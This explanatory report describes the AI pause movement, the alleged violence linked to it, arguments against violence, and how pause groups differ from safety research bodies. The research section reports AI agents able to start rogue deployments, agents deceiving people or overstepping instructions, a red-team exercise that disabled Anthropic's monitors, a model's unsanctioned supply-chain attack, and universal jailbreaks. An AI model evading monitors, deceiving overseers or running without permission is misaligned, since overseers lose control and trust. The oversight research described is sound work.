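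The London demand was much easier to meet because Hassabis only had to make a conditional promise. Amodei could hardly call for an end to AI development while running Anthropic, although he had already said publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe. By the following February, Hassabis had told an interviewer that he would support a pause if every other company joined, but no evidence connects his statement to the hunger strike. A hunger strike puts pressure on a company mainly through publicity, and neither strike attracted enough to harm a company that stayed silent.

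### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, a colleague at Stop AI, during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and warned OpenAI and the police that he might be dangerous.

On 21 November Kirchner, who was 27, failed to appear in court over the blockades, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. The same day, callers told police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. The next day, Stop AI said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies, but no attack followed. The group also said its members still cared about him.

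Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. At the press conference before her court appearance, Kaufmyn asked him on the livestream to get in touch, saying, "We're worried about you."

Stop AI dealt with the danger responsibly by reporting Kirchner, one of its own founders, to the police and accepting the damaging publicity that followed. But the alleged threat shows that a group's commitment to nonviolence can do little to guarantee how its members will act, since Kirchner had helped to found Stop AI on that principle and had led its peaceful blockades.

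Hall, whom KALW (2025) described that month as Stop AI's interim leader, still called the group nonviolent. By April 2026 Stop AI had five co-leaders and was saying that it had removed both founders in 2025. But one of them, Reichstadter, spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference in 2026, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and told guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. According to prosecutors, he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses and had written about his opposition to AI companies.

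He has pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges, including attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of prosecution, but in July his lawyers were not asking for it. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), a judge on 8 July scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

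Police also considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." None of his messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI says he never attended an event, joined a campaign or held any role.

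He also joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he got a firm yes and stopped posting, several months before the attack.

Both groups condemned the attack, and PauseAI banned him from its server. A moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Most of what is known about his contact with the groups comes from the groups themselves, which had good reason to play it down. But PauseAI volunteered the awkward details about the warning and the deletions, which makes its account more credible.

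### The rules on nonviolence

| Group | Breaking the law | Rule on violence | How it has enforced its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Rejects it | Condemns all violence, intimidation and harassment | Moderates its server; warned the accused, then banned him after the attack |
| PauseAI US | Rejects it | Prohibits violence | Vets volunteers; Elmore expelled Stop AI's future founders over civil disobedience |
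| Stop AI | Accepts it if nonviolent | Refuses to work with anyone who plans violence; bans talk of it on its forum | Expelled Kirchner and warned OpenAI and the police |

PauseAI's rules are easier to apply than Stop AI's. PauseAI obeys the law, so it can exclude anyone who proposes to break it, while Stop AI has to judge which lawbreakers might become violent. PauseAI Global can also stop a national chapter from using the PauseAI name if it breaks the code of conduct.

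No group can control people who act alone, and strict moderation may make them harder to notice. When a man asked Stop AI about violence, its answer kept such talk off its forum, but also meant that the group heard no more from him. Few volunteer moderators could tell which of these people were dangerous, but an unusual question like his might be worth a private conversation as well as a warning.

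PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI likewise wants to "give people something other than violence to do". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, believes the movement makes violence more likely, because constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence.

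Both effects are plausible, and the Altman case does not show which is larger. The accused spent two years on a server that offered many peaceful things to do, which evidently did not deter him. If he was psychotic, though, it is hard to know how much anyone's rhetoric influenced him. People whom the movement steered away from violence would never appear in the news. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, distinguishes people who want regulation or a pause from those who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and he thinks ignoring their concerns can make extremism worse.

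### Does belief in extinction justify violence?

Some critics go further than Weiss-Blatt and argue that the belief itself justifies violence. They reason that if 8 billion lives are at stake, an act that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. On this view, campaigners who renounce violence either do not believe their own warnings or have not thought them through.

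The calculation assumes that violence would reduce the risk, when it would probably increase it. Several companies in at least two countries build frontier AI, and they can replace people and buildings. A pause depends on governments, and politicians will avoid a cause they associate with terrorism. Elmore saw some of this in April, when the attack happened as she was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She had to answer questions about it when she landed. If an attack delayed a treaty and so raised the chance of extinction by even one in a million, the same arithmetic would give 8,000 expected deaths. This objection applies even if extinction is 99% likely, because violence would probably still raise the risk.

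Violence would also wrong its victims. Most people accept killing in defence of others only when a threat is immediate, nothing milder would stop it and force is likely to succeed. An attack on an executive or engineer fails all three tests. The danger is uncertain and depends on thousands of people's work, legal ways to oppose it remain open, and one death would not end it. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, might not accept these limits but should still be wary of a private calculation made in fear, because a mistake about the danger or the remedy would mean killing someone for no benefit.

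Critics can fairly point out that MIRI's draft treaty would allow governments to bomb data centres as a last resort, and ask why an individual may not do the same. The usual answer is that governments would act under published rules, and a country could avoid an attack by shutting the data centre down. Most people accept for similar reasons that police may use force when vigilantes may not. This answer is weaker when the target is a country that never signed the treaty, but that does not entitle private citizens to attack people.

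### Does a radical flank help the moderates?

A better argument for Stop AI's tactics is that they might help more moderate groups. Radicals could make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they could discredit the whole movement. Sociologists call either outcome a radical flank effect.

In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was the same in every version, and a second group whose methods were either moderate or radical. People supported the moderate group more when the other one used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The experiments are good evidence of a contrast effect, but they only measured people's opinions just after they had read about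 the groups.

Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so something else could explain the link.

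Radicals may still make themselves unpopular. In experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that tactics such as blocking roads and vandalism reduced support for the movements that used them. The results are compatible if turning against the radicals leads people to prefer the moderates.

Historical studies give less reason to expect a benefit from violence. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation. Campaigns were no more successful on average when armed groups were fighting for the same cause. They tended to have fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants were less likely to succeed. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 and found that counties near nonviolent protests became 1.6 to 2.5%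 more Democratic in presidential elections. He used rainfall to separate the effect of violent protests from other causes, and estimated that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968.

Some evidence suggests, though, that radical groups can help moderate ones. Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights organisations received much more money from outside donors as other Black groups became more radical in the 1960s. Donors may have wanted to strengthen the moderates against the radicals, but the movement was also winning support for other reasons.

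The evidence gives some support to nonviolent disruption and very little to violence, but the benefit of nonviolent disruption may not carry over to AI. People have to know of Stop AI to compare PauseAI favourably with it. Stop AI was much less well known than Just Stop Oil and struggled to get reporters to its own press conference. People also have to be able to tell the two groups apart. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, whereas Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth have very different names and histories. After the attack on Altman's home, Fortune introduced PauseAI and Stop AI together as "the anti-AI groups facing questions".

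## How pause groups differ from safety research organisations

Most people who work full time on catastrophic risk from AI do not campaign for a pause. Many of them work at safety research organisations, which mainly produce technical or policy research on making AI safe. They are not necessarily less worried than the campaigners. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, higher than the figures Hinton and Bengio have given. The organisers had invited people who already took the risk seriously, so the result is weak evidence about the views of AI researchers in general. But it does suggest that whether someone does research or campaigns depends on more than how worried they are.

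### What they produce

METR, the non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

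Redwood Research, in California, works on AI control, which means finding ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to get round their safeguards. One of its employees spent three weeks in 2026 with a METR employee attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and they found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Apollo Research, in London, looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that a new kind of training had cut covert misbehaviour by the model o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The trained model also produced more statements that it was probably being tested, which may account for part of the improvement.

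The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests the leading AI companies' models. In October 2026, it examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software other people rely on.

| Research body | Recent output | Pause group | Recent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Risk report on four companies' internal models, May 2026 | ControlAI | Draft British law to ban superintelligence, September 2026 |
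| Redwood Research | Test of OpenAI's monitoring, with METR, October 2026 | PauseAI | Rally of around 1,000 people, November 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Training against covert misbehaviour, with OpenAI, September 2025 | PauseAI UK | Open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise, August 2025 |
| UK AISI | Analysis of Mythos 5's attempted attack, October 2026 | PauseAI US | Volunteers' meetings with congressional offices, 2026 |

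Research can produce results that weaken the case for a pause, and a good research body publishes them. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions. It also reported that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. A pause group has little reason to publicise the second finding, but METR would be much less useful if it left it out.

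### How the work is supposed to reduce risk

METR wants to give the world evidence early enough to avoid catastrophic mistakes. Its readers are mainly people who can already act on a technical finding, such as a company's security staff or an official who decides what to test next. If METR shows that an agent can switch off a monitor, the company can fix it without any change in the law or public opinion.

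Pause groups think there is already enough evidence to justify a halt, but that politicians lack a reason to act on it. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conversation at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, a Green member, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. This is one conversation, reported by people who were raising money to build public support, and a politician may also ask for such support as a polite way to decline. Still, PauseAI's plan depends on many politicians agreeing with it and needing more public support before they act.

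In their view, a pause requires five things:

- a visible public mandate
- agreement among experts and other influential people
- political will in several major powers
- a technical plan that is ready to use
- the ability to turn a sudden event into political action

PauseAI works on the mandate, the political will and the readiness for sudden events, and leaves the rest mostly to experts and policy organisations. So it does not expect protest to be enough, and its leaders say they would back a different policy if a better one emerged. They campaign for a pause partly because a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand", which a researcher's list of qualified recommendations can't provide.

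Which approach looks better also depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Michael Dickens, in a review of the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, argues that policy research works best when experts have ten or twenty years to reach a consensus. If there are only a few years, governments will have to act on the ideas they already have, and advocates matter more. This is a good argument against waiting for consensus, but some research would still be urgent. Governments could not enforce a treaty next year without a way to check what chips were doing, and researchers have not finished working out how to do that.

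### Whom they hire

The research bodies compete with AI companies for staff and often recruit from them. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and an interim director who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led a governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. No pause group has anyone with comparable access to government, although ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office.

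Safety research is very hard for newcomers to enter. Many of the fellowships that train safety researchers accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, some 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete one in 2026, three or four times the field's entire technical staff in 2025. Research organisations cannot hire most of them, largely because they have too few senior staff to supervise juniors.

Pause groups, by contrast, can use almost anyone who accepts their demand and their rules. A maths teacher can write to politicians and then train others to do it. The groups are short of paid organisers to look after such people, but organisers are presumably much easier to find than senior AI researchers. An extra million dollars might therefore expand a pause group faster than a research organisation, though the faster expansion would not necessarily do more good.

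### What access costs

METR's risk report depended on information that the companies could have refused to share. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public version. A company could therefore keep an embarrassing detail secret, but according to METR (2026), it had no control over the rest of the text, including the conclusions.

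The restrictions also affect what METR's staff may say in conversation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff to base any comment about a company on public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model capable of a certain task. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model counts as a slip, because it helps outsiders work out which models it does have. New employees practise answering awkward questions.

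In return, METR learns things that campaigners cannot. In early 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The researcher also found that the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had had access to the researcher's notes, as they do to a model's written reasoning. METR therefore concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard.

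METR refuses money from AI companies and, unlike Humans in Control, also turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. But it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. This could make an evaluator reluctant to criticise the companies, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. METR has published weaknesses in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is some evidence that it is still willing to criticise them.

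AISI is in a different position because it belongs to a government that opposes a ban. The UK government announced AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". AISI has since set out the technical practices it thinks companies need most urgently, but it could hardly campaign against the policy of the ministers it serves.

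Pause groups have little access to AI companies to lose, so PauseAI UK could accuse Google DeepMind by name of breaking a promise. But with so little access, it has to base its claims on what journalists, whistleblowers and researchers have already made public. It also has an obvious interest in the conclusions it draws, so a sceptical politician will probably trust a METR finding more than the same finding in a PauseAI leaflet.

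### How they know whether they are succeeding

Research bodies can at least tell whether a particular piece of work succeeded. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways to get round a model's safety rules, and measure how long it takes to find one. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. But every system they tested was still vulnerable, and a model that is harder to trick into helping a criminal is not necessarily easier to control.

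It is much harder to tell whether research has made a catastrophe less likely. METR helped design an approach in which safeguards increase as measurements show a model becoming more capable, and it can cite the many developers that adopted safety policies based on this approach. Dickens objects that a company that fails to meet its own policy can rewrite it. Adoption is therefore a weak measure of success unless someone can hold the company to its policy.

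The obvious measure of pause groups' success is whether any government has agreed to a pause, and so far none has. Meanwhile, the groups count signatures, meetings and marchers, but these numbers can rise for years without affecting AI development. PauseAI's leaders concede that they cannot easily tell whether the money they raise would have done more good elsewhere. Research organisations face the same problem, but donors have more often trusted them despite it.

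### Four hard cases

MIRI was a research organisation for about two decades and now campaigns for a worldwide halt. Until around 2022 it worked mainly on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. In 2023 it adopted three new objectives: an international agreement to stop progress towards such AI, communication with a broad audience, and research. The following January, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It soon described its goal more bluntly as convincing major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide".

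MIRI had decided that alignment research was "very unlikely" to progress fast enough and that governments might be more willing to act than it had thought. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote in a statement to the US Senate that, after more than a decade of research, humanity was "nowhere near solving" the problem. He thought a solution might take several generations. This judgement deserves some weight because MIRI gave up most of its original work as a result. But MIRI had concentrated on mathematical theory, much of it before modern language models existed, so its failure is only limited evidence that the experiments Redwood and Apollo now run will fail too.

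The change shows in MIRI's budget plan for 2026, which set aside about $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance, according to MIRI (2025). It was looking for people with policy experience, clear writers and good spokespeople, and continued only a little technical alignment work. In the first half of 2026, it gave interviews, started a news channel named AI StopWatch and published six papers on technical governance, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). MIRI is now a pause group in that a halt is its main public demand, but it has no chapters, and its draft treaty is more detailed than most policy research.

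The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research, lobbies and organises public statements, but it is not a pause group. It helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that many companies have used to test their models. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to take safety precautions. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* explains that CAIS meant its one-sentence statement of 2023 to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas the Future of Life Institute's letter that year called for a specific policy. A research body can organise such a statement without losing much of its reputation for neutrality, but sponsoring a bill that large AI companies opposed was a bigger risk to that reputation.

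The Future of Life Institute does less research itself but has funded a lot of research by others. In 2015 it gave about $7 million to 37 projects on AI safety, and Dickens lists it among the funders that have recently invited proposals for technical research. It is also a pause group, having funded PauseAI and called for a ban on superintelligence. Scientists who take its money are not joining its campaign, although opponents may suspect that they are.

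Safety teams inside AI companies produce the same kind of research as Redwood or Apollo, with even better access. They can also get a finding into use faster than anyone else, since their colleagues are the ones who would have to fix the model. But they lack the independence of a separate research organisation. Their employer decides what they may publish and whether to release a model they are worried about, and it profits if their work makes the model easier to sell. Their staff are also sometimes less cautious in public than outsiders. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at higher than 10%, a far more sweeping statement than METR's rules would normally let its staff make about a company.

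### How large the two sectors are

Organisations working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, according to the most detailed public count. About 600 worked on technical research and 500 on other work, such as policy research and advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 was 400. PauseAI had 20 staff in the 2025 count and ControlAI had 10, so the two largest campaign groups made up less than 3% of the field. Including MIRI and the Future of Life Institute raises the share to about 4%.

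| Organisation | Full-time staff in the 2025 count |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | 75 |
| Anthropic's safety researchers | 40 |
| Google DeepMind's safety and governance staff | 40 |
| METR | 31 |
| OpenAI's safety and governance staff | 25 |
| PauseAI | 20 |
| Apollo Research | 19 |
| Redwood Research | 10 |
| Center for AI Safety | 10 |
| ControlAI | 10 |
| Future of Life Institute | 10 |
| MIRI | 5 |

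These numbers are rough because the count relied on web searches and guesses about how many people at each organisation worked on AI safety. Staff at one Berkeley research centre said it had nearly twice as many technical researchers as the count showed, while someone at a Cambridge institute thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there should have been counted. MIRI's figure is certainly too low, because its communications team alone had about seven people. PauseAI's is probably too high for paid staff, since its budget could not have covered 20 salaries. The count also leaves out many academics who study AI safety. The true share of campaigners is therefore probably smaller than 4%.

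The companies' numbers are particularly uncertain because outsiders have to guess who works on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a separate, rough estimate that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. That is more than the 105 in the table but still very few for companies of this size.

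The difference in money is greater. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, well over 100 times what PauseAI Global had spent in its first three years. The commitments may cover several years, and testing AI is expensive. AISI warned in July that tests with a small computing budget can understate a model's hacking abilities (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Protests cost almost nothing by comparison. Even so, $71 million would cover ten years of MIRI's spending at its 2025 level.

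Dickens estimates in his review that the field spends less than 10% as much on getting safety ideas adopted as on research. That spending includes people who brief politicians or draft laws without wanting a pause, so the pause groups' share must be smaller. He also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Dickens favours a moratorium and admits that he made no serious attempt to measure the totals. But even if spending on adoption were several times his estimate, spending on research would still be much higher.

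Many leaders in safety research do not defend this division of money. The 59 people surveyed in February 2026 could each choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy was among the most popular choices, while only 15% chose technical safety research. This does not amount to support for PauseAI, since advocacy can also mean private meetings about testing standards. Funders have made a similar distinction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave PauseAI US nothing in its main round of 2024 but offered MIRI $1.6 million in matching funds a year later. MIRI also wants a worldwide halt, so the fund's doubts about PauseAI US probably concerned something other than that demand.

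### Why each needs the other

Campaigners rely on researchers for most of their evidence. METR's graph of task lengths has become a standard way to show how fast AI is improving. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calling the graph the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Many people therefore depend on one measure, based mostly on software tasks, and a flaw in it would weaken many arguments at once. Incident reports are easier for the public to grasp. MIRI cites "a series of rogue AI incidents" in a recent appeal for action, alongside Jacob Coxon's resignation. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the most famous of these incidents, the hack of Hugging Face, a week after Bernie Sanders unveiled his bill.

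The same evidence can support a much weaker demand than a pause. A politician who reads that monitors inside Anthropic had flaws might reasonably ask for better monitors. To justify a pause, campaigners also have to argue that developers will not fix such flaws in time, and METR's report does not settle that.

Researchers cannot make anyone use their findings. AISI has "priority access to top models", but British law does not oblige companies to provide it. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without letting AISI test it first, AISI had good reason to avoid a public quarrel, because it wanted to see the company's next model. PauseAI UK had no such reason, and its open letter demanded in effect that the company let the researchers do their job. METR also depends on voluntary access. The four companies that opened their internal models to it could refuse next time, unless a law or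 the fear of a public row deterred them.

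## Disputes between pause campaigners and the AI safety community

Pause campaigners and AI safety researchers have argued since 2023 about how to treat the companies that build frontier AI. Some campaigners think nobody who fears that AI could cause human extinction should work for these companies, and a few say this publicly to individual researchers. Many researchers reply that such attacks drive away allies the movement cannot replace. The argument divided the campaigners around the beginning of September 2026, when PauseAI publicly withdrew its support from the leaders of PauseAI US.

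### Should people who fear extinction work at AI companies?

Pause campaigners and the AI safety community argue about Anthropic more than any other company. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and it had a safety team before it had a product. It now has more than 5,000 employees.

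Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The idea is that if one company shows it can build AI responsibly and still succeed commercially, others will have to meet a higher standard. In an October 2026 defence of the strategy, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), Amodei says this works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier.

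The argument for an individual is simpler. Anthropic will fill the job anyway, and it may be better if the person hired worries about extinction. That person can study the most capable models and object when colleagues cut corners. The public may also take a warning from an insider more seriously, as it did when Evan Hubinger backed up Jacob Coxon in September.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US rejects all of this. In *"Influence from within" on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, she reminded effective altruists that many of them had once trusted OpenAI as they now trusted Anthropic. She also doubts that safety research inside a company racing to build AI is worth much. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she predicts that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after a pause, with outside regulators who have real power. Other campaigners add that cautious employees make a company look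 respectable, which helps it recruit and keep regulators away. They also argue that a company can't set an example at the frontier without advancing it, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a funder of AI safety work to join Anthropic. In a long post explaining his decision, he wrote that AI had a significant probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". Elmore publicly replied with one word, "Sellout." She called the post "grade A cope", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. The article's interviewer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith and began to wonder whether that was too forgiving.

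One campaigner who admires Elmore disagrees with her about who can reasonably work at an AI company. He or she thinks it is reasonable for people who do almost nothing but safety research, or who have publicly committed to a detailed plan for using their influence. That standard would allow Hubinger's job but not Coxon's, which was to make models more capable.

There are good reasons for this compromise. A skilled engineer who joins a capabilities team speeds up the company's work and has little say over how the company uses it. Few people can do safety research at the frontier, so a good researcher who stays away may be hard to replace. But the compromise does not fully resolve the worry about respectability, since a company can advertise its safety team to investors whatever the team thinks of the company's plans.

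### The promise to pause

In 2023 many researchers hoped that AI companies would themselves pause development if it became necessary. That September, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which based the safeguards a model needed on its dangerous capabilities. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarises the policy in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as a pledge to stop building models if they outgrew the company's ability to make them safe.

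Hubinger defended such policies that October in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. He thought companies would more readily promise to stop under stated conditions than agree to stop at once. The conditions also specified what would have to happen before work resumed, and governments could later turn them into law. Paul Christiano, whose research centre had launched the team that became METR, wrote the same month that a lasting and well-enforced global pause would reduce risk further than even very good company policies. But he expected it to be politically difficult and costly, and did not want it to be the only option.

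If these policies worked, the public would have less reason to protest. Campaigners objected that each company wrote its own commitments, judged its own compliance and could change the commitments at will. Elmore has compared relying on voluntary commitments to leaving the abolition of slavery "to the whims of the guilty parties".

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The harshest reaction came from critics who had always had a low opinion of the policy. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now said Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety". She has long argued that the company worries too much about future catastrophes and too little about fraud and ordinary errors, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition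 in sector*. Other developers were also loosening their promises, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July.

By the campaigners' own analysis, Anthropic may not have given up much, because PauseAI had never expected a company to stop alone. If Anthropic had stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would probably have overtaken it within months.

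The change does much more damage to the idea that promises like this could replace law. Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause after less than two and a half years, as competition was getting fiercer, which is when the commitment would have mattered most. Amodei now says developers need to slow down together. He still rejects a halt, but he has moved closer to the campaigners' view that someone other than the companies has to arrange it.

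### Anthropic's record

The argument for joining Anthropic depends on what the company does with its position, so the company's supporters and critics have both listed its actions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published nine complaints about the company in October 2026, and Amodei answered him at length.

| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Compute deals worth $500 billion, a team designing its own chips and heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that began before Anthropic called for pacing |
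| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| No more unilateral commitments to slow down or stop | Necessary for flexibility |
| A weaker "compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of models | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter telling Congress that hacking by Claude was best understood as a configuration problem, which Anthropic later retracted | Anthropic could have handled it better |
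| Saying "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| A draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled it better |

Amodei's own list consists of decisions that lost the company money or political favour. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular. It delayed its Mythos model, filters biological questions very strictly, refuses to sell to Chinese companies and fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt the company, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He concludes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

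Anthropic's draft bill did the most to upset people who had been sympathetic. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it merely put Anthropic's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people will take any bill a company circulates as what the company is asking for.

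Most of the items on Amodei's list concern how carefully Anthropic builds and sells AI, while most of Calvin's concern how fast it is moving. Someone who thinks the main danger is careless development can therefore read both lists and feel reassured, but someone who thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence will care mainly about the first two rows of the table.

### Does campaigning cost researchers their credibility?

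Some researchers kept away from the campaign in 2023 and 2024 because they thought a pause was a mistake. Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, argued in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would cut safety researchers off from the more capable models they needed to study and shift development to less careful countries. Others did not oppose a pause but feared that protests would make the field look hysterical just as officials and AI companies were starting to listen to it.

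Elmore made the opposite case that year in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, and grew impatient with the researchers' caution. In a September 2025 conversation listed by Brapodd (2025), she said that safety insiders cared more about their reputation in tech circles than about reducing the risk. That criticism is unfair to people who need a reputation to get anything done, though some researchers recognise the problem. In a reply to Elmore in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, one researcher who works with AI companies complained that the policy professionals he met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. He thought that people who hid their opinions until they reached the top would find that nobody listened to them there.

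Some people object more to the style of the protests than to the demand for a pause. In one forum argument, a critic called the chants at a PauseAI demonstration juvenile and unlikely to build the relationships a pause would need. The crowd had shouted that Anthropic and Mistral suck and that Demis Hassabis was "reckless". A defender, in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, found this tame by the standards of student protests and thought that calling Hassabis reckless was at least defensible as a statement of fact.

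A deeper objection is that mass movements are hard to steer and may do harm even when they start from a true belief. A reader who put this to Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK gave environmentalism as an example of a movement that may not have done more good than harm. Miller called the objection probably the best argument against PauseAI, but replied that the present course was riskier. As counterexamples, he offered the abolitionists, the suffragettes, the American civil rights movement and the campaign against American XL Bully dogs, which Britain has banned. The examples on either side don't settle much, because people mostly remember the movements that won. Miller's claim that the present course is riskier depends on how likely catastrophe is without a campaign, which he and the reader already disagreed about.

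By 2026 there was some evidence on whether campaigning for a pause makes legislators and AI companies less willing to work with the safety community. ControlAI had talked about extinction to British legislators for more than a year and won over nearly half of those it met. Companies kept sharing their models with METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and none is publicly known to have cut off an evaluator because of something a pause group did. Researchers may still have lost goodwill in ways that nobody recorded, but the worst fears of 2023 have not come true. PauseAI US expects most of its benefit to come from making moderate safety measures easier to pass, a version of the radical flank effect.

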